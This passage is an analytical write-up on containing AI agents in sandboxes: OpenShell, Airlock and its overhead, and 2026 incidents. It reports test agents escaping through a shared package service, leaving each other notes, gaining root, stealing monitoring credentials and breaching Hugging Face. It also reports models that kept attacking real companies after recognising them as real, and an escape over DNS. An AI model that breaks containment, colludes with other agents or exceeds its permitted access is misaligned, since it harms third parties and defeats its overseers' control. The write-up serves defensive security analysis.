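NVIDIA's OpenShell, the sandbox in Singh and Srinivasa's follow-up experiments, puts its main check at such a point. NVIDIA's names for the parts can be confusing, because the program it calls the gateway manages agents, while a separate program permits or refuses their connections. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe four parts that matter for containment:

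- The gateway is the program through which users create agents, talk to them, and supply their policies and credentials.
- The supervisor, one for each agent, checks every outgoing connection against the policy. It adds the real credentials, opens the connection itself and passes the data back and forth.
- The broker is a small process without special privileges that starts the agent inside the sandbox. It intercepts the agent's network calls, sends them to the supervisor, and limits which files the agent can open.
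- An outer network block closes every path out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

The supervisor is thus both the policy filter and the mediator. Because an agent that evades the broker can still connect only to the supervisor, the outer block provides a second layer for the network, but it doesn't provide one for files.

Since the first releases, NVIDIA has moved the supervisor outside the agent's workload, according to its current description. *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design, in which the supervisor ran inside every sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process. An agent that broke out of those restrictions would have been in the same sandbox as the program that held its policy and credentials.

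The supervisor can also apply finer rules than a list of addresses. For some common types of traffic, it can let a program read from a service but not write to it. A rule of this kind might have let Cowork call the model but blocked the file upload, though somebody would first have had to realise that the upload was dangerous.

OpenShell also has a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within limits set by the operator. If they don't, it can produce an example of an action that the policy allows but the limits forbid. This could reveal a combination of permissions that a human reviewer would miss, but only if the combination breaks a limit that the operator thought to set.

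OpenShell combines existing Linux features, such as system-call filters and restrictions on files. As Open Source For You points out, it adds no new isolation mechanism to the kernel. That fits Anthropic's advice about standard components, but the supervisor, the broker and the prover are fairly new programs.

NVIDIA offers a companion monitor called Sentry. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) explains that Sentry runs on a separate processor, which in one of NVIDIA's server designs sits on the path between the agent and its model. From there, Sentry can observe the agent and quarantine it if it tries to cross its software boundary. This would avoid the blind spot that Cowork's customers complained about, but only on supported NVIDIA hardware. NVIDIA (2026) claims that Sentry contains threats within milliseconds, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies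 Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* remarked that the company had given few details of what that means.

### A separate virtual machine for the supervisor

OpenShell's sandbox and supervisor may be two containers on one machine, in which case they share the host's kernel. This makes a common-cause failure possible, because an agent with an exploit for that kernel could escape from the sandbox and then take over the supervisor, along with its policy, credentials and logs.

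Airlock removes this shared weakness. Abdollahi and colleagues, who work at Imperial College London and Microsoft, designed it after agents had escaped from several sandboxes in 2026. It runs the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host's operating system. If they shared one, both would be protected from the host, but the supervisor would not be protected from the agent.

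When the agent tries to open a connection, the broker passes the request through memory that only the two virtual machines share. The supervisor, in the other virtual machine, checks the destination and the type of request, then opens the connection through its own network interface. The agent has only fake credentials, and the supervisor substitutes the real ones in requests to approved services. File requests also go to the supervisor's virtual machine, where a second program checks them against the policy before it reads or writes the disk.

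In Airlock, the agent's virtual machine has no network or storage device it can use by itself, and a small layer of firmware prevents it from sharing memory with the host. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent has taken over its entire virtual machine, including the kernel, and that the host may be helping it. File and network requests would still have to pass the supervisor's checks. In Cowork, by comparison, an agent with root could switch off four of the six mechanisms. Airlock also comes closer than most designs to meeting Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check.

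The operator still has to trust the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine. Abdollahi and colleagues added about 12,600 lines of code to existing software, mostly in parts the operator has to trust. Some of that code reads requests directly from a virtual machine that may be hostile, so an error in it could lead to a takeover. Anthropic warns about new, custom components like this one, though it is small compared with an operating system.

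If the supervisor's virtual machine is compromised, so are its policy and credentials, but earlier audit records survive because Airlock sends them to an outside ledger where entries can be added but not changed. Airlock holds each new encrypted web connection until the ledger confirms the record, and it sends records of file use about every two seconds. Customers would get audit records the agent can't alter, which Cowork's opaque virtual machine doesn't offer. They would also have to trust Microsoft to run the ledger properly, since it is a Microsoft service.

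Airlock's two file checks, one through the broker and one in the supervisor's virtual machine, also both take their rules from the user's file policy. If that policy wrongly opens a directory, both checks will usually allow access to it. Built-in rules, which the user's policy can only tighten, give some protection against the worst mistakes.

Airlock also doesn't guarantee protection against misuse of services that the policy permits. If the policy allowed uploads to Anthropic's API and didn't check whose key the agent was using, the files from the shared folder would still reach the attacker's account. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and attacks that only stop the system from working, and they don't claim to close every hidden channel between the agent and a host that cooperates with it.

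### The cost of Airlock

Abdollahi and colleagues compared Airlock with an arrangement in which everything runs in one virtual machine:

| Measurement | One virtual machine | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput between agent and supervisor | Baseline | 4.1 to 13.5 Gbit/s | 51–70% lower |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs | 12% shorter |
| Round trip for a 256 KB message | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs | 118% longer |
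| Local processing per agent task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | 33% longer |
| Whole agent task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 7% longer |

The first row shows throughput for sockets, the connections programs use to exchange data. With ordinary containers, throughput stayed within 13% of the baseline, so the large drop comes from the stronger separation between the two sides. File access was at most 14% slower in most tests, but throughput fell by 35% for a program that saved each small write to disk before continuing.

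Most of this hardly affects an agent, because it spends over 70% of its time waiting for its model. The audit ledger adds about a quarter of a second to each new encrypted connection and raises the average task time from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds. An agent that copies large amounts of data would slow down more.

The 7% is a rough figure because it comes from 12 tasks with six runs each, and the number of steps the agent took varied between runs. On the tasks that used the disk most, Airlock was 4% faster because the agent happened to take fewer steps. Abdollahi and colleagues didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct.

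When Airlock's developers built the prototype, no processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale. They tested its functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a small circuit board, using software to imitate the protected virtual machines. They expect the overhead to be lower on a processor that has the features. They base their case for Airlock's security on an analysis of its design, and their experiments did not measure how well it withstands an attack.

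## Incidents of 2026 in which containment failed

Airlock's developers were responding to a year in which agents escaped several sandboxes. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet from an environment meant to be sealed and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations.

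Both companies were measuring how well their models could attack computer systems. They had therefore switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from doing so, and relied on the sandbox to contain them.

### One service behind many sandboxes

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report of 26 August that it ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. The agents also lacked the products' standard instructions and automatic review. OpenAI was in effect testing a sandbox without its gateway, but on its own research network instead of a copy with fake secrets.

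Each run had its own container, and separate network controls blocked direct access to the internet. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them contact Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI hosted inside its research environment. Artifactory acted as a mediator that could fetch packages from the internet on an agent's behalf, so the effectiveness of the internet block depended on the limits on what Artifactory would do.

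Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential, which agents used to leave each other notes without exploiting any flaw. Agents also found flaws that let them reach the internet through Artifactory, and they shared these in the notes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, explains that most agents in its training and tests were supposed to work in isolation from each other. Because of the notes, a way out that one agent found was available to the rest.

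| Control | What happened | Did the failure come through Artifactory? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and automatic review | OpenAI left them off for the test | No |
| Separation between agents | Agents exchanged notes and tools | Yes |
| Block on internet access | Agents got the service to make connections for them | Yes |
| Container around each run | Two agents gained root on the virtual machine that held their container | Apparently not |
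| Monitoring | It raised alerts, but staff let the tests continue or resume | No |

The internet block and the separation between agents suffered a common-cause failure. Running each agent in its own container did little to prevent it because every container used the same Artifactory service. The other controls failed for separate reasons, so removing Artifactory would not have prevented every failure.

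One layer held for a while after another had failed. On 9 July an agent with root on the virtual machine tried to connect to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The controls were effective against direct connections, but they had to leave Artifactory's own route open, and the agent then got out through Artifactory.

### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had warning signs long before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found that agents had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and also noticed the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

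On 4 July the agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it failed. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and took the service offline. They rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the functions they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service.

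At least two groups had seen the message board by then, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about it or what the agents' communication meant. They repaired the flaw they had found, but the rebuilt service could still reach the internet, and no further control stopped an agent that found another flaw. If they had known that agents had been getting out this way since May, they would have had good reason to cut the service off from the internet.

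In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises the response as a stopgap. He points out that OpenAI rebuilt the service without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. On 19 July agents used a public kernel flaw to escape Artifactory's container, then gained administrator access to a research cluster. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. An attacker with such credentials may be able to interfere with the monitoring layer meant to detect it.

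This activity finally set off the alert that led to a full investigation. It was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face, which had taken place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked the agents to that attack on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

### Hugging Face's own layers

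Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a system in which a language model separates real problems from routine noise in security signals. The company didn't yet know whose agents were responsible.

Its other limits had mixed results. One agent obtained a production machine's temporary credential, which let it read information about that machine. The resource-side check worked as intended, and the cluster refused the agent's requests for stored secrets.

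Elsewhere, agents did obtain secrets from Hugging Face's clusters. These included a key to its private network and another to its code repositories, so the agents could get past both the repositories' network restrictions and their login. They copied four private repositories. This looks like another common-cause failure, because both protections depended on the same set of secrets staying safe.

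The damage to Hugging Face's software was limited. The agents changed one private repository and proposed a further change, which was never released. Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images and found them clean.

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the admission rules on its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, which suggests that alerts had been slower then.

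### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first removed Artifactory from the research environment where the tests ran. It also required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine, and it temporarily blocked all outbound traffic. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the model mainly responsible.

The permanent design has two layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. Additional controls should stop a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can reach. These changes address the common cause directly, provided that the two network layers don't share administrator credentials.

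OpenAI now also uses automated monitors to examine its models' reasoning and actions and alert staff to suspicious behaviour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Staff therefore need a reason to continue, whereas in June the test continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it.

OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports that its production instructions and surrounding software can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. OpenAI ran the experiments behind both claims after it knew what had happened, and it describes some of them as preliminary. The monitoring may work less well against behaviour OpenAI hasn't seen before.

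The July agents worked for weeks and left their discoveries for others, so they didn't have to do everything at once. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in the service. OpenAI concludes that controls must overlap and be independent, so that agents would have to defeat all of them simultaneously. Independent layers give much less protection, however, if an attacker can defeat one, save the result and come back later for the next. The operator therefore has to notice the first failure and remove everything the attacker gained from it.

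### An internet block that was never in force

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a fictional organisation and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, machines that should have been sealed off from the internet were connected to it, and neither company knew.

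The models didn't have to defeat any control to get out, because nothing blocked their internet access. A stronger container or a more secure kernel would have made no difference. The models had trouble with their fictional targets, found real ones online and attacked those instead. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website.

Two other safeguards could have revealed the mistake. Anthropic says that either company could have checked every internet path before the tests and watched the logs during them. The first check takes little effort. Before each run, a program can try to connect to an outside address from inside the sandbox and block the agent from starting if the connection succeeds. OpenSSH's server now similarly does not proceed if its system-call filter fails.

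The same mistake also weakened the protection provided by the models' safety training. Anthropic believed that there was no internet access and told the models so in their instructions, so when the models reached real systems, they had good reason to treat those systems as part of the exercise. This was also a common-cause failure, because one false belief, rather than one piece of software, had left the network open, discouraged people from checking it and made the models less cautious.

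The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 realised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and didn't stop the attack in any of them. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. It published a harmful package in a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems.
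- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after it had broken in.

Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models but cautions that three incidents in different settings are not a controlled comparison. Even if newer models have improved, an operator shouldn't count a model's restraint as a layer of control when that restraint depends on the model correctly guessing what is real.

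The registry's security system limited the second incident by removing the package after about an hour. Nobody else seems to have noticed the incidents at the time. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 past runs. The two affected organisations that it had reached by 30 July hadn't detected anything.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It plans to monitor test records continuously and to check its suppliers more rigorously. These are suitable remedies for a sandbox that nobody had switched on, but they wouldn't have fixed the flaws in OpenAI's package service.

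### The September incident

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got outside its limits. According to Green, it used DNS, the service that looks up internet names, to contact an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model.

Name lookup is easy to overlook because almost every program needs it. Even Narasimha's sample sandbox permits it. The agent got out through name lookup, which, like Artifactory, is a supporting service that answers requests for many programs, so the incident is closer to OpenAI's July case than to Anthropic's open connection. It came less than a month after OpenAI published its plan to restrict such services. However, someone caught this agent, and the company stopped its training.

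### The dispute over the lesson

People disagree about whether the sandboxes in these incidents were badly built or sandboxing itself is inadequate for capable agents. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion article by the chief executive of Coder, argues that poorly built sandboxes are common and easy to escape, and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome at OpenAI. Coder sells development environments for programmers and agents, so its chief executive has a commercial interest in the answer.

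He supports this with a published scale that rates each part of a sandbox from 0 to 4. A part scores 0 if nothing enforces its limit, and 1 if the confined program can ignore the limit. It scores 2 if software enforces the limit but an operator could reconfigure it, and 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly. It scores 4 if the protected thing isn't in the sandbox at all, for example because there is no network device. He gives OpenAI's network boundary about 2 and its credential handling 0 or 1.

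These scores are guesses, and he admits that public disclosures gave too little detail to grade most of the environment. He also describes the service the agents got through as running inside the sandbox. OpenAI describes it as a shared service outside the individual containers, which is why one flaw affected so many of them.

The later evidence still supports much of his case. OpenAI removed the package service, tightened its network limits and moved workloads into virtual machines, all of which it could have done before July. An operator can often install the packages an agent needs before it starts, then give it no network route. He is plainly right about Anthropic's tests, because a working internet block would have prevented those incidents.

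Under the scale's guidance, operators should combine products and take the highest score for each part, but this method doesn't account for anything the products share, such as a kernel. The Coder executive notes that the scale also doesn't cover what happens after containment fails, and that it rates the quality of logs but not how quickly a person finds out about a problem. The events of July illustrate both of these gaps.

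Airlock's developers don't trust software isolation alone, so they rely on the processor as well. Schneier (2026) gives a similar warning in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quoting a tester who became convinced that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a capable agent after seeing how often OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber succeeded against one. Even a harmless feature such as a display gives the agent more to attack.

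The quoted author objects to standard virtual machines with unnecessary features, and the Coder executive would presumably want to remove those features too. They disagree about whether a carefully reduced software sandbox would be enough. The known escapes by agents inside OpenAI were from containers, which share a kernel with whatever lies outside them. Those escapes are good evidence against relying on a container, but they don't help much in judging a small virtual machine with few devices.

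Neither a better virtual machine nor a special processor would stop agents from passing each other instructions through services they share. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green notes that agents in separate sandboxes did this through a shared package store, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. Personal assistants could do the same through email, chat and shared documents. Green thinks this supplies the ingredients of a worm, a malicious program that spreads itself between machines. He adds that OpenAI's researchers have shown that models can pass on such instructions, though nobody has yet seen it happen outside a test.

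Each assistant in Green's example could remain inside a perfect sandbox, because reading and sending messages is part of its job. Separating the agents would mean either giving up some useful communication or checking what passes between them. Giving up communication is realistic for tests like OpenAI's, where agents had no need to communicate, but much harder for an assistant whose purpose is to answer its owner's email.

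### The attempts that nobody counted

None of these reports gives a failure rate for sandboxes, because none fully counts the attempts that sandboxes stopped. OpenAI mentions a few blocked attempts, such as one to reach the internet through Artifactory on 8 May and the blocked connection on 9 July, because they were part of a successful break-in. Thousands of other agents may have tried something similar and failed without any publication recording it.

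Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to a break-in. That fraction measures how rare these incidents were in Anthropic's tests, but it is misleadingly small as a failure rate for sandboxes. Anthropic chose runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and it doesn't say how many of them actually had an open connection or how many models looked for one.

The tests also differ from ordinary use. OpenAI had trained the main model in its incident to be highly persistent, and it gave some agents far more time to work on a problem than its products allow. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent that summarises reports has much less reason to look for a way out of containment, although an attacker who takes control of it could give it a reason.

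Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies whose controls failed. These companies have the best records, but also reasons to stress rare circumstances and later improvements. Anthropic, for instance, compares its own incidents favourably with OpenAI's. Some outside checks exist. Hugging Face's records helped confirm OpenAI's part in the attack, and OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published a separate report on the agents' behaviour. When Anthropic disclosed its incidents, it was discussing a similar review with METR.

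The incidents are also a poor test of how well a sandbox contains the harmful actions that a working gateway misses. The companies had deliberately removed the safeguards that would have served as the gateway, so the agents could try any action against the sandbox, not just those a gateway would have missed.
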